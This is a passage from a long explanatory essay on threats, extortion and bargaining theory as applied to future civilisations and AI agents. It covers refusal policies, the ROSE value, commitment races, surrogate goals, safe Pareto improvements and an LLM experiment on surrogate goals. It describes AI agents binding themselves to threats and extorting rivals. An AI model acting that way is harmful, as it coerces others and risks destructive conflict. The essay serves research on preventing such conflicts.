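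A division into large regions might still leave some racing between neighbours. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a mailing-list exchange, Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, so the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to see. Geometry gives Dai some support, because a region ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the border, so a race confined to the border would use up a much smaller share of the region. That advantage disappears if each region strips its interior to supply the border.

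## How threats and extortion destroy value

Rivals who have agreed on who owns what, and have stopped racing for more, can still try to enrich themselves by threatening each other. A threat is a conditional promise to do something harmful that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do. Extortion is using threats to obtain concessions.

### Threats, warnings and trades

The economist Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes threats from warnings, which state what someone would do anyway. A shopkeeper who promises to cut prices if a competitor does is usually giving a warning, because matching the cut would be a sensible response. If the warning works, both sides benefit. A driver who promises to ram any car that doesn't give way is making a threat. Ramming achieves nothing once the other car has failed to yield, so the driver needs a way to commit to it beforehand.

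In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) modeled blackmail as a game in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so victims have reason to doubt the threat. Threateners can overcome this doubt by irrevocably committing to punish, putting up something they will forfeit if they back down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or seeming (or being) irrational. They must also assure victims that complying will spare them because, as Schelling points out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a victim who expects to die either way has no reason to obey.

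If someone refuses a threat and the threatener carries it out, the victim ends up worse off than if the two had never met, whereas a refused trade leaves both parties as they would have been. This comparison distinguishes threats from trades in most cases, but some are hard to classify.

Schelling counts a long strike over a few cents an hour as a threat, because it may cost the union's members more than the raise would bring them. Workers who leave for a better-paid job are not threatening anyone. Even the strike, though, deprives the employer only of labour that the workers never owed, and may leave it no worse off than if it had never hired them.

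Some threats create value, and the penalty for not paying taxes may be one of them. A state gains nothing directly by jailing people who don't pay, so the penalty is a threat with the same structure as a gangster's demand for protection money. But each taxpayer may prefer a country where everyone has to pay to one where nobody does, and might vote for a threat that applies to everyone, including themselves. Most treaties would also be hard to enforce without threats.

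Nuclear retaliation is also a threat in the strict sense, because killing a hundred million people cannot stop an attack that has already happened. Ellsberg classed deterrence and blackmail together as coercion, though a deterrer demands only that the other side leave things as they are, while a blackmailer demands something new.

Even a purely defensive threat can fail. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calculated how strongly a government must suspect an attack before it prefers to strike first. Suppose it values peace at 100, striking first at 40 and being struck first at 0. It prefers to wait if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is below 60 per cent. If the enemy's missiles are easy to destroy, striking first might be worth 80, and an estimated chance above 20 per cent is then enough to start a war that neither side wanted. Ellsberg used this reasoning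 to argue against a plan to put exposed American missiles in Europe, because they would have added little to the punishment for a Soviet attack but given the Soviet Union more reason to fear an American one.

### Alice, Bob and the animals

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not care at all. Alice can bind herself to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. She has nothing against animals and threatens to mistreat them only because Bob cares about them.

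Suppose that Bob can achieve 100 by his own values if left alone. Alice demands resources worth 30 to him and threatens to cause suffering that he would count as a loss of 60. If Bob gives in, he ends up with 70. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he ends up with 40. Either way, he would have been better off if Alice had never existed. He keeps the full 100 only if he refuses and she is bluffing. If she is still free to choose after he refuses, she will back down, because carrying out the threat would leave her worse off by 1.

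*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the payoffs match those of an ordinary negotiation. Once Alice has committed to her threat, any payment below 60 leaves both her and Bob better off than if she carried it out. But they are better off only compared with the disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails, and Alice has deliberately made Bob's disagreement point worse.

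Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold a good that she could provide with little sacrifice. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about these threats, because Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob for the same sacrifice by threatening a specific harm. They add that victims today have much less legal recourse when someone threatens to withhold a good.

A law might not be able to stop Alice. *Blackmail* (Berman, 2010) states the usual principle that if people may do something, they may also threaten to do it. So if mistreating animals is legal in Alice's territory, the threat probably is too. Blackmail is the well-known exception, since it can be a crime to threaten a legal act. *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) traces this puzzle to the principle that motives rarely matter in law. A court would have to consider Alice's motives,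 because she could pass off her threat as a warning by claiming that she had always planned to open a factory farm. A universal ban on cruelty would avoid that problem, but Alice would have to accept it, and it would cost her a source of income.

### When the victim pays

If Bob pays, no animals suffer, but Alice gets resources he would have used. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, she spends them on things he doesn't value at all, so he loses the full 30. If she spent them on something he valued half as much, he would lose 15. The resources have only changed hands, so this is not strictly a conflict loss. Whether the extortion makes the future better or worse depends on whether Alice's values are better than Bob's.

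MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such transfers might not cancel out among many actors, because people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats. These people would lose resources to extortion and never win any back that way. If Bob gave three extortionists in turn 30 per cent of what he had left, he would keep only about 34 per cent of his original resources.

Caring about others also gives extortionists more to threaten. If someone wants only a comfortable life, an extortionist can threaten only that life, but anyone who can breed an animal can hurt Bob, because he cares about animals. A tyrant who wants a monument in every galaxy has a similar disadvantage to an altruist, since extortionists can threaten any of the monuments.

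A single controller would have no powerful rivals who could extort resources from it. But if Alice is the controller, she has everything instead of the 30 she could have extorted. The danger of losing resources to people like her therefore supports single control only if someone more like Bob would win. Someone who refuses to make threats seems less likely than someone like Alice to win a struggle for control.

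### When the threatener carries it out

An executed threat does more damage than a transfer because it creates what someone most wanted to avoid. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, the effect of putting a small but meaningful share of all resources into such harm depends on how one adds up good and bad things.

On some moral views, value has no upper limit, and twice the resources can produce twice the value. Suppose a share *s* of resources goes to carrying out threats, the rest goes to the best possible use, and each unit spent on threats does *w* times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The total value is then (1 − *s*) − *ws*. If *s* is 1 per cent and *w* is 1, the total is 0.98, a loss of only 2 per cent. If *w* is 100, the total is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

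Bads could weigh more heavily than goods for moral reasons, as they do for people who give priority to preventing suffering. They might also take fewer resources to produce. A threatener looks for the worst harm that a given amount of resources can produce, while most other resources may go to uses that are far from ideal. If the other 99 per cent of resources produced only a tenth of the good they could, roughly in line with MacAskill's guess about the future, bads ten times as intense as the best goods would be enough to cancel that good.

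Other moral views put a ceiling on how good a future can be, which makes it matter whether goods and bads are counted together or separately. Under a simple formula with a ceiling of 1, *x* star systems full of good things are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), so one system is worth 0.5 and nine are worth 0.9. If goods and bads are counted together, a future with ten good systems and one equally bad one is worth 0.9, because the bad system cancels out one of the good ones. If they are counted separately, with the same formula for the bads, that future is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41. It is then worse than a future with five good systems and no bad one, which is worth 0.83.

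A civilisation could reach roughly 10²² stars, and at that scale this difference becomes enormous. The goods will come close to the ceiling, so if bads are counted separately, a single terrible star system is enough to halve the total. One per cent of resources would be 10²⁰ terrible systems. The table applies the formulas to that case, with the other 99 per cent going to the best possible use.

| How value adds up | Bads as intense as goods | Bads 100 times as intense |
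|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Ceiling, goods and bads counted together | about 1 | below 0 |
| Ceiling, counted apart, equal limit on bads | about 0 | about 0 |
| Ceiling, counted apart, no limit on bads | far below 0 | far below 0 |

Executed threats do the least damage when value has a ceiling, goods and bads are counted together, and the bads are not too intense. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this combination hard to accept. If a million galaxies of bads exactly balanced a much larger number of galaxies of goods, adding one pleasant star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. The ceiling also has to apply only to the value our own civilisation adds. If it applied to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's share would be so small that its value would grow almost in proportion to resources.

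They consider it more natural to count goods and bads separately. But this standard is so strict that a single controller might also fail it. One star system filled with cruelty among 10²² does the same harm whether it results from a threat, an accident or the controller's indifference.

Preventing threats would also not guarantee a mostly-great future on views that set no upper limit on value. If several actors each want as many resources as possible for a different, very specific purpose, they have little to offer one another in moral trade.

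### Would anyone carry out the threats?

These results all assume that some threateners follow through. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate how often that would happen, and write that they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". Little public work exists on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and a demanding one, because it would mean 200 million galaxies devoted to harm out of the 20 billion that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate are within reach.

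On the simplest theory, the share would be zero. Schelling observed that the more certain a threatener is to follow through, the less likely they are to have to. If Bob can see that Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat, he pays 30 to avoid losing 60, and she leaves the animals alone. Perfectly credible threats would therefore never be carried out, but they would make extortion as profitable as possible.

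The simple theory fails if Bob has already bound himself to refuse. If Alice had known this, she would have had no reason to make the threat. But if each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, Alice carries out the threat and both lose. Schelling noted that after a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo it, and people who have staked only their reputations can look for an excuse to back down. A perfect commitment allows no excuse, so the technology that makes threats believable also makes a clash irreversible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments alongside extortion among the dangers of AI agents that can bind themselves, and suggests limits on that power as one direction for research.

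Alice may also misjudge how much Bob cares. She may do best to make a large demand and accept some risk that he refuses, as a state may when it doesn't know what war would cost its rival. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* adds that greater military power encourages states to make riskier demands, which fail more often.

AIs that could inspect each other's workings would make fewer such mistakes, but Bob's skill at reading Alice wouldn't necessarily protect him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because that player can commit and rely on the other to see it. Schelling likewise thought real ignorance or stubbornness might be the best defence, as long as the threatener notices it in time.

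Perfect credibility might also make threats larger. According to Schelling, a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. If everyone believed Alice, she could threaten ten times as much suffering, and this would add little to her expected losses if her threats rarely failed. A threat to cause a loss of 60 that fails one time in five destroys 12 on average, the same as a threat to cause a loss of 600 that fails one time in fifty.

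When targets are not certain that a threat is serious, threateners have a further reason to do harm, since carrying out part of the threat shows that they mean the rest. Actors may therefore carry out threats most often while they are still learning whose commitments to believe. Bob could try to avoid being threatened by making it known that he never gives in, but Alice has to know and believe this before she commits to carrying out her threat.

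## Bargaining policies that give others no reason to threaten

If Alice makes threats only for gain, she will not threaten Bob once she knows that he never gives in. The simplest reply to the second premise, that independent actors cannot prevent conflict losses themselves, is that each of them could adopt a bargaining policy that makes threats unprofitable. Extortion would then end without one actor controlling the future.

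### How often a target can give in

Bob can sometimes give in and still leave Alice no reason to threaten him. Suppose Alice gains *g* if he obeys and loses *c* by carrying out the threat if he refuses. If he gives in with probability *q*, her expected gain from threatening is *qg* − (1 − *q*)*c*, which is negative when *q* is less than *c*/(*g* + *c*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 2, the threshold is 1/6. If Bob gives in one time in ten, Alice expects 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so she does better to leave him alone.

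The threshold falls as threateners lose less by carrying out their threats. When Alice threatened Bob's animals, she demanded resources worth 30 to him, and following through would have left her only 1 worse off. If the resources are worth as much to her, Bob has to give in less than one time in 31 to deter her. Carrying out a threat could even leave the threatener better off, in which case no refusal policy would work. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out one threat makes the next more credible. The essay's guess is that a ruthless reputation usually hurts the threatener on balance, but it describes this as far from clear.

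Bob's firmness also has to be visible to Alice, or shared by nearly everyone, to protect him. Suppose one target in five always obeys, the rest always refuse, and Alice can't tell them apart. If she gains 10 when a target obeys and loses 2 when she carries out a threat, each threat is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 to her on average. She therefore threatens everyone, including Bob, and carries out four threats in every five.

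### Refusing unfair splits some of the time

A similar policy works for ordinary bargaining. Suppose A and B have 10 to divide. A proposes a split, and if B rejects it, neither gets anything. B thinks 5 each is fair. If B would accept any offer, A will offer 1. If B rejects everything below 5, A has no reason to offer less, but both may get nothing if they honestly disagree about what is fair.

Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* presents a middle course, taken from a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If A demands 6 and offers B 4, but B thinks 5 each is fair, B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so A gains nothing by demanding more than 5. In general, if B thinks A deserves *f* and A demands *d*, B accepts with a probability just under *f*/*d*. This is the same condition as for threats. By demanding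 6 instead of 5, A stands to gain 1 and lose 5, so B's probability of accepting must be below 5/(1 + 5) = 5/6.

B gets 3.3 on average from an offer of 4, whereas always refusing it would get B nothing. One of Samin's readers suggested the simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. An even split would still be A's best proposal, but B would accept an offer of 4 only 40 per cent of the time instead of 83 per cent, so much more would be lost to honest disagreements.

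The target can give in most often, without making threats worthwhile, when carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener badly. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Suppose each loses 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average. A driver who meets someone committed to going straight can swerve 97 per cent of the time, and the committed driver gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, which is less than the coin toss would give. Bob can't give in to Alice that often, because carrying out her threat would hurt her so little. Partial refusal therefore helps least against threats that would do great harm but hurt the threatener little, which are the ones that worried MacAskill and Moorhouse most.

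The rule also requires B to know what the other side stands to gain and lose. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about this to refuse outright. A can also exploit the rule by making repeated offers. If A opens by offering 1, which B accepts about half the time, and offers 5 after a refusal, A averages 7. B can prevent this by haggling first, applying the rule only to A's final offer, and then refusing every later offer, even a fair one. But A may have an honest reason to come back with a better offer, such as finding that its alternatives were worse than it thought, and B can't easily distinguish this from a trick.

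The more two actors disagree about what is fair, the more they waste. Suppose A and B are dividing 10. If each thinks it deserves 6, A offers 4 and B accepts just under two-thirds of the time. If each thinks it deserves 9, A offers 1 and B rejects it about eight times in nine, leaving both with nothing.

### Why standard solutions reward threats

Partial refusal needs a standard of fairness, and the best-known standards in game theory reward threats. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, two parties who can pay each other split equally whatever they gain over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal. In a later version with variable threats, each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and these declarations set the disagreement point. An equal split then favours whoever would suffer less from failure, so each party declares the action that most increases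 its own disagreement payoff minus the other's.

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, note that all the major solutions of this type agree when two players know the whole game and can pay each other. They build a fuller theory around this shared answer, which they call the cooperative-competitive or CoCo value. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) explains how to calculate it by splitting the game into a team game, in which both players receive the average of their payoffs, and a contest, in which each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. If *a* is the highest payoff in the team game and *z* is the most the first player can guarantee in the contest, the first player gets *a* + *z* and the second gets *a* − *z*. The players choose the actions that produce the largest total payoff, and one pays the other to reach these amounts.

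Suppose Alice acquires a way to cost Bob $1,000 but doesn't want to use it. The team game stays the same, because their combined payoff is still highest if she doesn't use it. But she can now win an extra $500 in the contest, so under the CoCo value Bob pays her $500. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, objects that this encourages everyone to invent worse and worse ways to hurt each other, just to improve their bargaining position.

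Diffractor traces the problem to one of the assumptions behind the CoCo value, that having more options never makes a player worse off. In chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well because any sensible opponent swerves, but with a steering wheel the same driver would face demands to swerve sometimes. Dropping the assumption makes other solutions possible. Diffractor first considered counting only fallbacks that each side would want to carry out, given the other's fallback. Bob could then ignore harm that Alice would inflict only to win the negotiation. But a game can have many such pairs of fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them. A reader also objected that Alice could adopt a policy of doing the harm if talks fail, which would make her threat real.

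### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed a different formula, the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"). Suppose Bob owns some land and has three ways to use it. Keeping it to himself is worth 60 to him and nothing to Alice. Sharing it is worth 50 to him and 30 to her. Using it as Alice would like best is worth 10 to him and 40 to her. With no deal, he keeps it to himself. Sharing produces the largest total, 80, so they should share the land and use a payment to adjust how that total is split.

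The formula is based on an imagined game in which chance decides who moves first. The first mover can pay the other player just enough to make cooperating slightly better than acting alone. The most the first mover can extract is therefore the largest total still available minus what the other player could get alone. Alice can extract 80 − 60 = 20. Bob can extract 60, because if he commits to keeping the land, the total is 60 and Alice can get nothing alone. Each player's ROSE value is half the largest total plus half the difference between what that player can extract and what the other can. Alice gets 40 + (20 − 60)/2 = 20 and Bob gets 60, so they share the land and she pays him 10.

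If Alice gained the power to destroy 100 of Bob's value whatever he does, using it would lower the largest total from 80 to −20 and what Bob could get alone from 60 to −40. The difference would still be 20, so the power would gain her nothing. The table compares the two formulas.

| Alice's power over Bob | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 70 | 20, 60 |
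| Destroy 100, whatever he does | 60, 20 | 20, 60 |
| Destroy 1,000, whatever he does | 510, −430 | 20, 60 |
| Destroy 100 unless he uses the land as she likes best | 55, 25 | 30, 50 |

Diffractor proved that such powers change nobody's ROSE value in games with any number of players who know the game and can pay each other. The proof covers powers that cost nothing to use, have a fixed limit and do the same damage whatever the victim does. Diffractor also proved that every player gets at least as much as it could guarantee alone. When one player can act and the other can only pay, as in the land example before Alice has any power, ROSE is the only rule that meets five conditions:

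- Both players get at least what they could secure alone.
- No possible gain goes to waste.
- Duplicate options make no difference.
- Extra options never hurt the player who acts.
- Powers to destroy the other's value make no difference.

Diffractor had no equally satisfying argument for ROSE in wider classes of games. The rule also has some odd results. For example, it gives a baker who has already made a loaf, and can only sell it or throw it away, about a cent for it, because the loaf is otherwise worthless to the baker. A reader who raised this case suggested that the baker and customer agree on a price before the loaf is baked.

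The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness, which Diffractor concedes. If Alice can destroy 100 of Bob's value unless he does what she likes best, he can get only 10 without her cooperation. The total is then 50, so she can extract 40 instead of 20, and her ROSE value rises from 20 to 30. It would still be 30 if she could destroy 1,000 on the same terms. Her reward no longer depends on how badly she can hurt Bob, only on what she can get out of him, which removes much of the reason to invent worse harms. But the proof doesn't cover threats, the most important case, because they are conditional by definition.

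When players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, and the players must then bargain over which to use. Diffractor has not proved that every such game has any. How to extend the formula to players with secrets, who are the most likely to misjudge each other, is also an open question. Most importantly, the theorems describe a way to divide gains but give no reason to expect that rational agents would adopt it.

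### Commitment races

A refusal policy deters only those who learn of it before they commit. Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that look only at the expected consequences of each action and ignore how they got into their situation. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to anyone who has already committed to a threat, so each wants to commit first. They would all be better off if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner, perhaps while it still knows very little. Who counts as first depends more on what the agents have learned about one another than on when they commit, so an agent can lose the race just by working out what its rival will do.

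Targets can cause a disaster this way too. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each bind themselves to punish bullies but use different standards of fairness. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 67 and B gets 33. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their demands add up to 117. Each regards the other as a bully, so they go to war. Kokotajlo does not think such disasters are the default, but worries that an AI can commit itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its code.

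Yudkowsky replied that a commitment race can trap only agents who respond foolishly to a rival that seems committed. If someone locks in a demand for 6 out of 10, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability just under 5/6 no matter when they did it, so they would gain nothing by committing early. In the example with 100 to divide, B would accept A's demand almost 75 per cent of the time instead of going to war. Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably cope, but was less sure that the AIs people build would be rational in this sense from the start. Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky then agreed that he could not resolve a basic difficulty.

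In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a policy of partial refusal ends the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or if others choose their best response to it. Neither is certain. To avoid being exploited, B ignores A's commitments, but A can ignore B's policy for the same reason, make a large demand, and hope that B is one of those who give in. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

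Alice and Bob both have to choose whether to give in. But if Alice carries out her threat, she loses 1 and Bob loses 60, so she can hold out for longer. She can also leave him alone and look for someone more likely to give in, while he can't choose who threatens him.

Alice might also disguise her threat as something beyond anyone's control. A driver swerves to avoid a falling boulder because refusing to swerve won't make boulders less likely to fall. Samin's readers pointed out that this gives threateners a reason to make their threats look like natural hazards, or to send a subordinate with no authority to negotiate. Samin answered that the driver should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody set rolling to influence drivers. This is good advice only if the target can tell the two apart.

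Another proposal, from *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), is for both sides to commit before they look at each other's commitments, and to promise a mild punishment if the other claims too much. If both claim 51 per cent of a pie, the punishments leave each with 47 per cent, so a small overlap does limited damage. Within days, the essay's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. One side seems to gain by adding an exception to its commitment for rivals who committed without knowing it would do so. The exception avoids a clash with those rivals, and it can't have encouraged their demands because they didn't know about it. But if many targets reason this way, committing blindly to a large demand becomes advantageous after all.

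Yudkowsky has also suggested a way to limit the damage when ideas of fairness differ. After a refusal, each side offers a series of deals that get worse for both, but worse faster for the side making the offer. If the fair deal gives each side 100, the next might give the proposer 98 and the other side 99, and the one after that 96 and 98. Two sides with fairly similar standards would eventually reach a deal that wastes a little but avoids a war. DiGiovanni objects that an aggressive AI may refuse to take part. It may expect its rival to back down from a real conflict, and fear that the rival would demand more once the procedure had removed the danger. To persuade it to take part, the rival would have to prove that it would have made the same demand without the procedure, which is hard to verify.

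### Updateless agents

Some theorists expect advanced AIs to avoid commitment races by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the facts of its situation, even if a different action looks better now. Suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $100. On tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predicted that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays. For the same reason, an updateless Bob can refuse Alice's threat without having committed to refusing beforehand, if refusing was the better policy before she made it.

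The researcher Martín Soto argues that this does not end the race, because Alice can be updateless too. If she judged at the start that most targets give in, she will carry on even after learning that Bob refuses. In the game of chicken described earlier, going straight is the better bet for a driver who is more than 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve. If two updateless drivers each begin 96 per cent sure of this, they crash. Each followed the best policy given their own expectations, but those expectations could not both be right. If each driver lost only 10 in a crash, being 65 per cent sure would be enough, so agents who mind conflict less need less confidence to risk it.

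Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can react to each new fact in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide, when it knows least, which facts should affect its behaviour. If it lets a rival's commitments influence it, the rival can exploit this, but if it ignores them, the two may end up in conflict. Which policy looks better depends on what the agent believed at the start, and Soto sees no reason to expect all superintelligences to start with compatible beliefs.

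Higher intelligence may not help much, because the rivals become smarter too. A better Go program beats humans more easily, but a copy of itself is still hard to beat. Smarter agents will find better ways to coordinate and better tricks for getting a slightly larger share, and nobody has shown which will improve faster. Soto thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences could easily coordinate from the start without falling into commitment races, but allowed that practical measures suited to the agents that actually exist might almost eliminate the problem.

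### The price of refusing

Some threats are worth obeying, such as the penalties that enforce treaties. If Bob refuses every threat, nobody can hold him to an agreement. If he makes an exception for legitimate penalties, he and Alice may disagree about which ones are legitimate, just as they may disagree about what is fair.

Refusal also has to deter enough threats to justify the harm when it fails. Suppose Bob loses 30 each time he gives in to a threat like Alice's, and 60 each time he refuses and the threatener follows through. Refusing is the better policy only if the number of threats carried out against him is less than half the number of demands he would otherwise have met. If the threatened loss is 600, it must be less than one-twentieth. The worse the threatened harm, the more reliable deterrence has to be, and threateners who commit too early or misread Bob make it less reliable.

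A small power that could lose everything in a single attack would not survive to benefit from a reputation for firmness. A policy of never giving in helps it only by preventing threats, because if a threat arrives anyway, sticking to the policy means destruction. But if others can predict that it would give in at that point, the policy won't deter them. People who count goods and bads separately have a similar problem even in a very large civilisation, since on their view a few executed threats could cancel most of the civilisation's value.

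## Making carried-out threats harmless

Refusal policies aim to prevent threats, but they don't reduce the harm when a threat is carried out anyway. Independent actors could also accept that bargaining will sometimes break down and arrange for those breakdowns to do no damage. Each side would keep the bargaining power it already has.

### Surrogate goals

Suppose an AI agent negotiates on behalf of Bob's business. Alice tells it that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. Bob could prepare by giving his agent the extra goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and weighting it equally with preventing her from spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, so she loses nothing by switching. If it refuses and she follows through, she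 is $100 poorer and Bob is unharmed.

The extra goal is called a *surrogate goal*. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death threats comes to care intensely about preventing platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres almost never occur, so the goal doesn't interfere with the rest of the person's life, but an extortionist can threaten to make one.

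If the agent minds both outcomes equally, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore has the agent mind the surrogate outcome slightly more.

In the earlier example, Bob loses 30 if he gives in to Alice and 60 if she carries out her threat. Suppose he gives in 80 per cent of the time and she always follows through when he refuses. He then loses an average of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 per threat. A working surrogate goal would reduce this to 24, his average loss from giving in. If the threatened harm were 600 and he gave in equally often, the surrogate goal would cut his average loss from 144 to 24. So surrogate goals help most against the most harmful threats, where partial refusal is weakest.

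Surrogate goals can also make threats more attractive. Baumann notes that death threats are illegal, unlike threats to make a platinum sphere. If the surrogate goal made threats 50% more common, Bob's average loss would rise from 24 back to 36. But if the harmless threat is too hard for Alice to carry out, she will ignore it. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) gives the target's gain as the chance that the threatener follows through, times the harm, times the chance that the surrogate threat is the easier one for the threatener to carry out. If that last chance is one half, Bob gains 0.2 × 60 × 0.5 = 6 per threat instead of 12. Whenever the surrogate threat is easier to carry out, Alice also has a stronger bargaining position.

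The ideal surrogate would therefore cost Alice almost exactly as much as the original threat, even as circumstances change. Baumann considers this hard to arrange, since better mining could make platinum spheres cheap. Alice might also threaten both things at once to increase the pressure. Baumann proposes a surrogate that can get worse without limit, such as a sphere that matters more the larger it is, so that Alice can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead.

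Surrogates can also fail when several people care about the same thing but choose different surrogates for it. A threat to kill someone frightens the whole family, but if each relative has chosen a different surrogate, a threat against one surrogate influences only one relative. Alice may then prefer to make the original threat. Several powers that all cared about animals would have the same problem and would need to coordinate their surrogates.

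### Keeping the stakes and removing the damage

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a more general idea. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

In their example, oil has just been discovered in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country lets a commission of experts decide whether to send the army to claim the desert or hold back. If both claim it, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

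The two governments could instead order their commissions to raise no army, but to treat a clash of claims as if it were still worth −3. The commissions would have the same choices and the same stakes as before, so they should choose in the same way. But a clash that would have led to war would now leave each country with 1 instead of −3, since neither would have an army. Each order applies only if the other government gives the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would be open to invasion.

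If each commission had a one-in-four chance of claiming the desert, the chance of war would be one in sixteen, and the new orders would raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. But neither government has to know these odds, because even one that is sure its rival will back down loses nothing by agreeing.

This is why safe Pareto improvements don't require agreement on what is fair. Under the new orders, the commissions still divide the desert as they would have anyway, and only the outcome that both countries dread changes.

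Two powers could use the same principle to replace a real war with a simulated one. When A and B committed themselves to demands of 65 and 45 out of 100, a random draw that gave A the same 60 per cent chance of winning as a war would have left each of them 10 better off, on average, than fighting.

However, both have to keep bargaining as if failure meant a real war. B would accept 35 to avoid a war worth 30 to it, but has no reason to accept 35 if the alternative is a draw worth 40. A could then get no more than 60 by negotiating, whereas it might have got almost 70 by threatening a real war, so A might refuse to take part.

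The replacement can also be a milder conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a half share, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They might agree that if their demands clash, each will try to seize control without using such a device. The fight would still be dangerous, but both prefer it to one in which the device is set off.

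Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on representatives who follow an order to act as if a harmless outcome were harmful. Actors who decide for themselves would know that a clash was harmless, so they might make larger demands. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this by keeping the losses real. Suppose two drivers are playing chicken, and a crash is worth −9 to each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The drivers agree to write their choices down instead of making them on the road. If both write "straight", they both swerve but each pays 12 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash.

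The drivers sell the right to this payment in advance and share the price. If each writes "straight" one time in six, the payment of 24 falls due one time in 36, so the right to it is worth two-thirds. Together the drivers then average 6 instead of 5⅓, because the buyer receives the 24 that a crash would have destroyed. Neither driver has any reason to become more reckless, because writing "straight" risks the same loss as before.

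### A test with language models

In April 2026, Caspar Oesterheld, Maxime Riché, Filip Sondej, Jesse Clifton and Vincent Conitzer published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, they tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as the models would to ordinary threats. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys an entry in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

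They compared four methods:

- Prompting: the model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answers ordinary ones.
- Three-step scaffolding: a program consults the model in three separate conversations. The model first decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version.
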